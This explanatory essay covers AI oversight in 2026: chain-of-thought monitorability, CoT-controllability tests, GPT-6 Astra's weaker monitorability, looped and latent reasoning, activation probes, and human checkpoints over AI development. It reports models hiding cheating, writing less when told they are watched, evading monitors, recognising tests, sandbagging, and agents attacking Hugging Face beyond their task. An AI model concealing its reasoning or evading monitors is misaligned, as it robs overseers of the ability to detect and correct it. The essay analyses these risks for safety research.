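In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was less monitorable on average than the older GPT-5 Thinking, though the change varied widely across evaluations. Monitorability rose substantially, to nearly 100%, on agentic misalignment, which tests whether an agent acts against the interests of the people it works for. It fell on several other evaluations, including some health questions, a test of how stored memories affect advice, and impossible tasks.

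OpenAI read the supposed false alarms in the health and memory evaluations and found that the monitor had correctly flagged reasoning in which the model discussed using the added information. The evaluations counted these as false alarms because the information hadn't measurably changed the final answer. OpenAI concluded that the model was not less monitorable on these prompts.

The explanation is convincing for those two evaluations, but it doesn't cover the impossible tasks, where the monitor caught a smaller share of the cheating. OpenAI said it would investigate the overall decline further. Until someone reads the individual cases, a change in g-mean² could mean that the model writes less about its behaviour, that the monitor misinterprets it, or that the test mislabels it.

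### Whether models can control their reasoning

A model that could choose what appeared in its chain of thought might hide its plans whenever it suspected someone was reading. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities released CoT-Control to test this ability, which they call CoT controllability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to reason entirely in lowercase, avoid certain words or add a particular word to every sentence.

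Among 13 reasoning models, current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% at following instructions about their reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 36.1%. The models scored far higher, between 37.8% and 69.3%, when the instructions applied to their final output. They evidently understood this kind of instruction but had trouble following it while reasoning.

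In one example, GPT-5.2 had to solve a problem without using the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation. It used the word several times, wrote, "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already," and then used it four more times. Stronger models were also more likely to mention the instruction in their reasoning even when told not to, which would make an attempt at concealment easy to spot.

OpenAI found that larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, though the advantage levelled off. Control fell as models reasoned for longer, partly because each additional sentence is another chance to slip. If a model has a 99% chance of following a rule in each sentence, it has about a 90% chance of following it throughout 10 sentences but only about 13% throughout 200. The same would apply to a model that had to keep every mention of a plan out of a long trace.

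Reinforcement learning reduced control too. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell more than tenfold during training on maths. Such training does not reward the model for following rules about style, although OpenAI says it does not yet know why control is so low.

Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points, according to The Decoder. The researchers also used software to search for prompts that would improve control. It found some that helped with the instructions used in the search, but these prompts helped much less with new instructions.

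These results are reassuring for monitoring. If a model can't stop using one word after noticing its mistake, it would probably struggle to write a convincing innocent account of a complicated plan while carrying the plan out. OpenAI also found little sign that its newer models were getting better at controlling their chains of thought. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled 0.3% of chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

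But a model that scores close to zero on CoT-Control can still learn to reveal less in its reasoning through further training. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions about their reasoning, and the study didn't test whether fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, would help them do so. The agents that Baker and colleagues trained learned to hide their cheating without being instructed to.

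The instructions are also only a rough proxy for concealment. To hide a plan, a model would need to leave it out or give a believable alternative, and it might be better or worse at that than at following style rules such as writing in lowercase. OpenAI proposes using the scores as an early warning and now reports them in its system cards. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) cites later work in which a small amount of fine-tuning did raise controllability, and its own results show a mixed relationship between controllability and monitorability.

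## Signs that monitoring is getting harder, May to December 2026

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that the conditions that make monitoring work might not last. The models in OpenAI's March 2026 study rarely managed to keep even one word out of their reasoning when told to avoid it, but six months after that study the company released a model that followed such instructions more often than not.

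### What experts expected to weaken

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit groups for their report *Loss of Oversight*. They examined five sources of evidence about an AI system: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs), its memory, and training for honesty. They concluded that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" without effective intervention.

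AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists several foundations of oversight, including models' habit of reasoning in text, their limited ability to game evaluations, and internal representations that people can interpret. It identifies more than 20 ways oversight could weaken. One was already visible in May, when frontier models were getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. Another, a switch to architectures that reason in hidden internal states, would do much more damage.

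These changes could also compound. Suppose a model behaves well in a test because it has recognised the test. The developer knows to discount the result if the model writes this down, but has no reason to doubt it if the model can recognise the test without writing anything. AISI adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so the loss of some of them could go unnoticed.

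The experts disagreed about how much of this would happen and how much it would matter. They differed on whether latent reasoning, which uses numerical steps instead of written ones, would replace written reasoning. They also differed on whether monitoring a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm if software could block or undo suspicious ones. If so, losing the chain of thought would be much less serious. They also disagreed about whether tests that give a model a chance to misbehave reveal anything about its behavior in real use, and whether a model trained to be honest or transparent would stay that way outside training.

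Taylor, the lead author, gave a personal view on LessWrong that was less gloomy than the report's title. He thought oversight was "pretty decent" at the time, because people could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, often by reading the chain of thought or getting them to admit it. But he suspected this was the easy version of the problem, because more capable models would be better at subverting oversight and recognising their circumstances, and would do work that people found harder to understand.

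The report recommends that developers track and publish changes in these properties, design systems to preserve them, and invest in other techniques in case they fail.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates ordinary tests of monitorability from adversarial tests, which examine how well the model can control its reasoning and evade a monitor.

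The clearest change was in CoT controllability, which OpenAI tested with the same kind of tasks as in March. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In March, no current frontier model had scored above 15.4%, and OpenAI had seen little sign that control was improving. These findings remained reassuring for about half a year.

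In some tests, OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, and the model then sometimes wrote far less. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no chain of thought, so a monitor reading those records would have the same evidence as one that sees only actions. Monitorability fell further when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring.

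Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra could not yet consistently disguise its reasoning on more complicated problems, though OpenAI said it was improving. This is what we would expect from the argument from necessity, since a model that needs its written text to solve a hard problem has less freedom to change what the text contains.

Other results were better. According to Forkast, Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express reports that Astra also produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flagging system relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of that improvement could come from Astra writing less of it. In a separate AISI test, though, Astra often acknowledged the limits of its assignment in its reasoning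 before exceeding them, so its chain of thought could still reveal misbehavior.

OpenAI says in the system card that, for a public release of this size, the main protection against a misaligned model is the model's alignment, and that monitoring gives visibility and an extra layer of safety. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post by Zvi Mowshowitz, praises this statement but argues that OpenAI plays down how much monitorability it has lost. Relying on alignment to make up for weaker monitoring is also difficult. OpenAI says it has used chains of thought to understand how its models are misaligned, so when the reasoning becomes less informative, the company has less evidence that the alignment has worked.

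### The dispute over looped layers

In September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model could hide its thinking in unprecedented ways. Much of the argument that followed was about a design called recurrent depth, or looping.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a looped model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one and reuses the same layers before it produces a token. A model that runs through 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while using less memory. This appeals to developers because it makes the model cheaper to run.

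Looping also lets the model do more calculation between one written token and the next. If the small network in the earlier squaring example ran through its layers twice, it would need to write down one intermediate number instead of two, so a monitor would have less to check.

Understanding AI treats recurrent depth as a change OpenAI introduced with Astra, and says it seems to be partly responsible for Astra's lower monitorability. This claim was unconfirmed in September. According to Sify, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that looping had appeared in research for years, and that nobody had publicly confirmed it was responsible for Astra's monitorability. He thought the connection was much weaker than some headlines suggested.

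OpenAI disputed the more alarming reading. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reports the company's position that it did not deliberately make Astra's reasoning less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

If that is right, the argument from necessity still applies to Astra. Running through the layers twice only doubles a model's opaque serial depth, so the model still has to write a great deal down to solve a long problem. By contrast, 1,000 steps of reasoning in internal states would multiply that depth by about a thousand.

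But GPT-4 was more than three years old, and the comparison leaves out the models in between. OpenAI hasn't published the real layer counts, but suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 had 100 layers and Astra's predecessor had 60. Astra could pass information through the equivalent of 200 layers and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but it would be more than three times as deep as the model it replaced. Depth also sets only an upper limit on serial calculation, so better training could let a model do more without writing, even at the same depth.

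The critics' larger worry was that if a little looping makes a model smarter and cheaper, its developer will be tempted to use more. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, warned that scaling up this kind of opaque recurrence could destroy chain-of-thought monitorability, according to Forkast. Pachocki said he too was worried about monitorability, and that OpenAI had not gone very far towards weakening it. The company was discussing practical standards with outside organisations, according to Al Bayan.

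Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first and second on the 2025 position paper. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account, and Korbak believes OpenAI fired him over his warnings about monitoring. In a joint letter, the three asked frontier companies not to proceed with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. This demand is firmer than the one in the position paper, which asked developers only to weigh monitorability against other considerations.

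### OpenAI's study of what changed

On 10 November OpenAI published a study of how its models changed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. It used two proxies for monitorability. The first was how well a model could solve problems without a chain of thought, which indicates whether it needs to write its reasoning down. The second was CoT controllability, which indicates whether it can alter what it writes.

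The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the study linked the decline in transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to growing capability. So by November OpenAI had named architecture as one of the causes, which makes the September concerns harder to dismiss as speculation. But this doesn't show how much of Astra's decline came from looping.

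The study considered pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Earlier experiments suggest how each might affect the two proxies, although none of those experiments involved Astra.

**Pretraining.** Larger networks can do more without writing out their reasoning, and OpenAI found in a March study that larger open-weight models also had somewhat more control over their reasoning.

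Extra depth in a model's architecture should mainly affect the first proxy. It could also raise the second indirectly, because a model that does more computation between tokens can write a shorter chain of thought, which is easier to control.

In the March study, reinforcement learning had reduced controllability, so Astra's high score is surprising if OpenAI simply did more of the same training. A length penalty could raise controllability, and so could rewards for following instructions if they also affected the reasoning.

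**Model-generated data.** A model trained on another model's text can pick up its habits. If the earlier model compressed or tidied up its reasoning, the new model could learn to do the same, even if the new model's chain of thought was never rewarded or penalized.

The two proxies don't measure evasion directly. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning by habit, which Korbak and colleagues called propensity. A model that can follow an instruction to avoid a word may never try to deceive anyone. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. The researchers therefore treat both proxies as indirect signs of risk.

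That makes them useful mainly as early warnings. A rise in either means a model has more opportunity to misbehave without leaving evidence, and the developer has to run other tests to find out whether it does. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz says monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both the reasoning and the actions, but he doubts this will last.

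### How much a model can solve without writing

On 2 December, AISI published results from its testing of frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One of these properties is how much a model depends on written reasoning. AISI measured it by making the model answer maths problems without writing any working, then finding the most difficult problems it could still solve. AISI expressed a problem's difficulty as the time a strong student competitor would need to solve it.

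*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (Phoenix/凤凰网, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competitor about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

Both figures are estimates of how long the problems would take a person, not how long the model spends thinking. Human time is a rough guide to how many dependent steps a problem needs. A student might spend half an hour looking for the right theorem and two minutes applying it, while a model that recognises the type of problem could go straight to the theorem. So the result doesn't mean that Astra could silently plan an attack that would take a person 40 minutes to plan. But the same caution applies to the 6-minute figure, so the difference between the two is still hard to dismiss.

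Understanding AI cites a different, independent test that supports the same conclusion. In that test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At that ratio, if Fable 5.1 solved 30% of a set of problems, Astra would solve about 79%. If Fable 5.1 solved 5%, Astra would solve about 31%.

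A clean chain of thought provides less reassurance as models become able to solve more problems without written working. On a problem that needs written working, missing steps are suspicious because the model shouldn't have been able to get the answer without them. Monitors lose this clue as short or empty traces become normal. METR's detector relied on it to catch models giving correct answers that they hadn't derived.

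### Leaving things out on instruction

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. This is closer to concealment than writing in lowercase is, because a model hiding a plan would have to leave the plan out of its reasoning. Phoenix reports that recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

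Even a model with Astra's degree of control is less likely to follow an instruction throughout a longer trace. If it had a 60.9% chance of following the instruction in each 1,000 tokens, independently of the rest, it would follow it throughout a 10,000-token trace about 0.7% of the time. Mistakes probably cluster in certain tasks, so the true figure could be much higher, but it should still fall as the trace gets longer.

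Long traces therefore remain the best protection against this kind of concealment, but a model that reasons well without writing needs fewer of them. If Astra can do in 1,000 tokens what used to take 10,000, it can also omit something when instructed to far more reliably while doing the same work. OpenAI and AISI measure these two abilities separately, but each can make the other a bigger problem for monitoring.

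AISI's finding applies only to models given an explicit instruction. The report gives no figure for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use, which is what a developer would most want to know.

Models also considered whether they were being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In both cases the text still revealed the suspicion. Monitoring is harder when a model has the same suspicion but doesn't write it down, which Mowshowitz says Astra sometimes did.

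AISI found in simulated tests that recent models were generally better than earlier ones at acting without alerting a monitor, although OpenAI had found Astra easier than its predecessor to monitor from actions alone.

Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its earlier models. Looping at OpenAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless Google made a similar change to its architecture. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. But it saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

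### Latent reasoning

A looped model does extra calculation before each token, but it still produces the token. Latent reasoning goes further and removes the written steps. After a pass through the network, the software feeds the numbers from the final layer back in as the next input, instead of a token. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, and then the model gives its answer in text.

One attraction of reasoning in internal states is that each state can carry much more information than a word. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, or about 17 bits, while a state is a list of thousands of numbers. A model may therefore need far fewer steps, which makes it cheaper to run, but oversight is harder because nobody can read the steps.

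*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) tested whether other methods could recover what a monitor loses when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. It compared four versions of a small language model with about 1 billion parameters: one that answered directly, one that wrote out its steps, and two that used latent reasoning. One latent method, CODI, trains a model to reach the same internal state before its answer as it would after written reasoning. The other, SIM-CoT, also trains a separate decoder to turn each latent step back into the corresponding written one.

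One problem is to work out how long John, who writes 20 pages a day, will take to write three books of 400 pages each. The version with written reasoning gives two steps, 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 / 20 = 60, before the answer. The latent versions give only the answer. On a set of such problems, the direct version got 25.5% right and the version with written steps got 61.9%. The latent versions got 55.5% and 56.1%, which is most of the gain in accuracy from written reasoning, but they showed no steps.

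The monitor had to detect when a model relied on a user's hint. As in the earlier hint experiments, the researchers inferred reliance from a change of answer. They used correct hints because a model would rarely reach a wrong hinted answer by itself, so a monitor could have detected reliance on a wrong hint just by checking whether the answer matched it.

The latent models made little use of hints at first. On the maths problems, they did worse with a correct hint than without one, so the researchers trained all four versions to exploit hints. After this training, each version answered correctly more than 90% of the time when given a hint.

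They then compared three kinds of monitor. The first read the model's ordinary text. The second read a translation of the latent steps, produced either by SIM-CoT's decoder or by the logit lens, a method that converts an internal state into the words it would be most likely to produce. The third, an activation probe, examined the network's internal numbers as the model wrote the answer.

The probe was the most consistent monitor across tasks and kinds of model. The network's internal state evidently still contained evidence that the hint had decided the answer, even when the reasoning had left no text. On maths problems, monitors that read written steps could do as well as the probe, because the working often didn't lead to the answer. If the working about John's books came to 50 and the model answered 60, a reader would know that the 60 had come from something else.

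For the latent models, monitors trained on the translated steps also caught up on maths, but not on questions about everyday knowledge. Several explanations can support the same answer to those questions, so there may be no mismatch to find. On new sets of questions, the monitors largely kept their accuracy on maths but lost some on the other questions.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in their tests, monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text. This is encouraging because it suggests that a switch to latent reasoning wouldn't make oversight impossible. But the models were tiny by current standards, and they reasoned for only a few steps. Relying on a hint also takes no planning, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a probe could uncover a long, hidden plan, the case where losing readable text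 would matter most.

The researchers knew which answers the hint had changed and could train the probe on them, but a developer looking for sabotage may have very few real examples, or none. Using a probe also requires access to the network, so outside investigators would depend on the developer's cooperation even more than they do now.

### Reading internal activations

A simple probe is a weighted sum. If a₁ to a_d are the activations at some point in the network, the probe calculates

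score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for examples of the behaviour and low for the rest. A trained probe takes very little compute to run.

Probing is attractive for monitoring mainly because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. A probe might detect deception in an answer with no chain of thought. It might also make different mistakes from a language model that reads the text, because it uses different evidence. That would make it more useful than a second language model for checking the first one's alerts.

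OpenAI has begun to combine activation probes with monitoring of models' reasoning. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the probes form the first layer of the company's expanded monitoring system. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the whole record to decide whether a person needs to step in.

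Probes are not yet good enough to replace the other layers. *Rogue AI agents*, a LessWrong post, describes AISI's research on sandbagging, in which deception probes did well while a text-only monitor did worse as the tasks got harder. The probes also got worse in later experiments with larger models, harder tasks and models deliberately trained to misbehave, which are the conditions in which a developer would most need them.

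A probe also detects only what it was built to detect. A high score might indicate deception, but it won't reveal what the model is being deceptive about, what it plans to do next or which of its earlier actions were part of the plan. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, are trying to answer questions like these. According to Understanding AI, the field has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models. By contrast, much of what is known about the July attack on Hugging Face comes from reasoning that OpenAI's agents wrote down.

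## The argument for human control over AI development

The record that OpenAI's agents left of the Hugging Face attack was useful only because people had the power to act on it. The argument for human control over AI development is that people must keep that power even as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

Human control over development has four parts:

- People set the aims of the research, including which risks are acceptable.
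- People approve the consequential steps, such as starting a large training run, putting a new model to work inside the company or releasing it.
- People can see what the AI systems are doing well enough to judge it.
- People can stop the work, which takes both authority and technical means.

The parts depend on one another. A manager needs to know how the last training run went to make an informed decision about approving the next one, and an engineer who sees a problem during a run can act on it only if they can stop the run.

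Controlling AI development is different from overseeing a finished product. If a hospital uses a model to draft letters to patients, a doctor might check each letter before sending it. The doctor oversees the product but has no say in whether the developer lets the same model write training code for its successor. Elon Musk's reaction to calls for a slowdown illustrates this difference. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect the hospital but leave each developer free to use its withheld models for research.

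The worry is much older than language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might act too fast for people to intervene, so they should be sure its purpose is the one they want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

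### From unverified aims to checkpoints

The present argument combines Wiener's concern about aims with Good's concern about machines that build machines:

1. Developers cannot yet verify that a model has the aims they intended.
2. A flawed model that helps to build its successor can pass on the flaw or hide it.
3. Monitoring catches only part of this.
4. So people must keep checkpoints in the development process, with the power to halt it.

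The first three statements are empirical, and new evidence could overturn any of them. The fourth also depends on a value judgement, that avoiding a severe and perhaps irreversible mistake is worth some delay, and on an empirical assumption, that decisions will be better with people at a checkpoint than without them. Most of the objections concern that assumption or the downsides of delay.

AI developers largely accept the first premise. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points to the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task. The attack shows that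 a model can behave in ways its developer didn't intend. The stronger claim, that developers can't reliably check for such behavior in advance, rests on the lack of any accepted method. If interpretability research produced one, the argument would be much weaker.

The second premise is harder to test. A model that works on its successor might write training data or the code that scores attempts, run the safety tests, or build the monitor. An error in any of these could affect the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally graded chains of thought, which shows that such errors can escape notice. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's concern that under full recursive self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose ..."

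Whether a flaw compounds depends on how much of it each generation of models passes on to the next. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and that rate doubles with each generation, it will exceed 1% after seven generations, whereas if checks and retraining halve it each time, it will fall below one in a million over the same period. Flaws that make a model worse at its job will probably shrink, because developers have a strong reason to find and remove them. A flaw that raises test scores, or doesn't affect them, could easily grow.

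As for the third premise, monitors miss some misbehaviour even when the reasoning is readable, and evidence from later in 2026 suggests they will miss more.

The argument leaves open where the checkpoints should be. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes several for an American law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model, began using one internally, or released one. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable.

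Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait. A 60-day wait would allow at most six such generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, even if building a model took no time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which would allow at most 26. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model.

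These limits would hardly affect a company that releases a few major models a year, but they would matter a great deal if AI systems could build a successor in a week. The limits also depend on what counts as "much more capable". A developer could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into ten small ones, each below the threshold, unless the rule measured the total gain since the last wait.

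### How much of the work AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the model "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

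Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. An AL5 system would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved.

The index measures who does the work more than how well people check it. An engineer who carefully reviews a finished AL4 task may have more control than one who directs every step of an AL3 task but skims the code. The 26% figure therefore means that control over about a quarter of the research depends mostly on the quality of supervision, not that people have lost control of it.

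OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had worked less time than its people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

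People were still steering much of this work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI will naturally want to reduce that share, but each intervention is a chance for someone to notice an agent doing something odd.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share, which fits the company's statement that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. But agents were monitoring training runs notably more than in January, so people seem to have handed over some of that work while still setting the aims. Whether people still set the aims is uncertain, because OpenAI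 measured output in tokens, and one short recommendation about which experiment to run next can matter more than thousands of lines of code.

Both companies were measuring themselves. OpenAI calls its methods preliminary. Anthropic built its index from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. Anthropic had even weaker evidence in February, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence in this area as almost entirely dependent on patchy,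 voluntary company releases.

METR published an outside assessment in November, after Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stresses METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, and McCandlish accepted that this made the report harder to check. METR's estimate supports the general picture of rapid automation,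 but it doesn't confirm the 26% because it measures speed.

### What people can read

About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Suppose each wrote 1,000 words of reasoning an hour, which is an invented figure and probably a low one. Together they would write 30 million words an hour. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 an hour, so

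readers needed = (30,000 × 1,000) / 15,000 = 2,000

That is 2,000 people reading at every moment. Agents work all 168 hours of the week, so the company would need about 8,400 readers working 40 hours each. They would have no time to look anything up, discuss a doubtful passage or read the code.

Anthropic therefore has AI systems do nearly all of the reading. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

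Business Today also reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one or two million.

If people read only the fifty cases that AI monitors select, they can't learn from those cases what the monitors missed, even if the cases are well chosen. A week with few alerts, like a falling alert rate in training, could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors failed. The problem would be worse if the monitors and the agents came from the same family of models, since they might well share blind spots.

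One way for people to check the selection without relying on the monitor is to read transcripts chosen at random. Like the audits that Redwood Research proposed for training errors, this works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones, which may be more dangerous. If a problem affects one transcript in 10,000, reading 50 at random gives about a 0.5% chance of finding an example, and a 95% chance requires reading about 30,000.

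Another check is to plant records of known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many the monitor finds. This works for rare behaviour, but only for the kinds somebody thought to plant, and planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

With both checks, people would know roughly how reliable their monitors were, without knowing what most of the agents were doing. This would give them less control than reading everything, but no company could hire enough people to do that. People would also have to choose the samples, the planted cases and the thresholds themselves, because if a model chose them, there would be no independent evidence that the monitors were reliable.

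### When approval becomes a formality

A common objection is that people who approve requests all day stop thinking about them. The Daily AI Digest, a newsletter, reports Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approved 97% of the assistant's requests for permission. In a study of 1,053 people, an automatic classifier reviewing the requests matched or beat manual approval on safety, and in August Anthropic made the classifier the default for most subscribers.

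An attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The comparison with the classifier is better evidence, although it comes from the company that sells the product. According to The Decoder, Anthropic takes the more general view that requiring manual approval of every action adds friction without necessarily making agents safer.

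The best way to keep human approval meaningful is to ask people for fewer decisions and give them time to examine each one. An engineer who gets 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even with no other work to do. A group that decides ten times a year whether to start a training run can spend weeks on each decision, reading the evidence and questioning the people who produced it. Human control over AI development needs this kind of approval much more than it needs quick approval of individual requests.

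Large decisions can become formalities too, especially if everyone involved knows that a refusal would waste months of work. It probably helps if the work can't proceed without explicit approval and if the reviewers don't report to the people whose project is waiting. A checkpoint that has never stopped or changed anything deserves some suspicion, although a very careful company could have the same record.

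### AI researchers working on safety

Another objection is that human involvement could make AI less safe by slowing safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 test in which nine AI agents worked on an alignment research problem and scored 97%, against 23% for two human researchers. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If AI systems are this much better at the work, keeping people at the centre of it could do more harm to safety than good.

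One test doesn't establish that much. The problem had a score, so the agents could try an idea, see whether the score improved and try again. Much safety research has no such score. Someone has to decide which dangers to study and whether a good result in the laboratory is evidence of how a model will behave in use.

The second premise also matters most in safety research. A wrong result in chemistry usually shows up when somebody tries to use it, but a wrong result in safety research can look like evidence that a model is safe. If a flawed model designs the test for its own flaw and the test finds nothing, the developer may train the next model with unwarranted confidence. This could happen without any intent on the model's part, because it might have the same blind spot as the system it was testing.

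People can keep control of AI development and still use AI for safety research. Amodei's proposed waiting period would let a company keep using its new model for safety research while it held back on capabilities. A sensible division is for AI systems to produce the research and for people to check it by methods the systems didn't choose, then decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. Anthropic's figures suggest there is room for more such research. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for the company's AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. The company warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research needs more thought than computing.

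### Rivals who keep fewer checks

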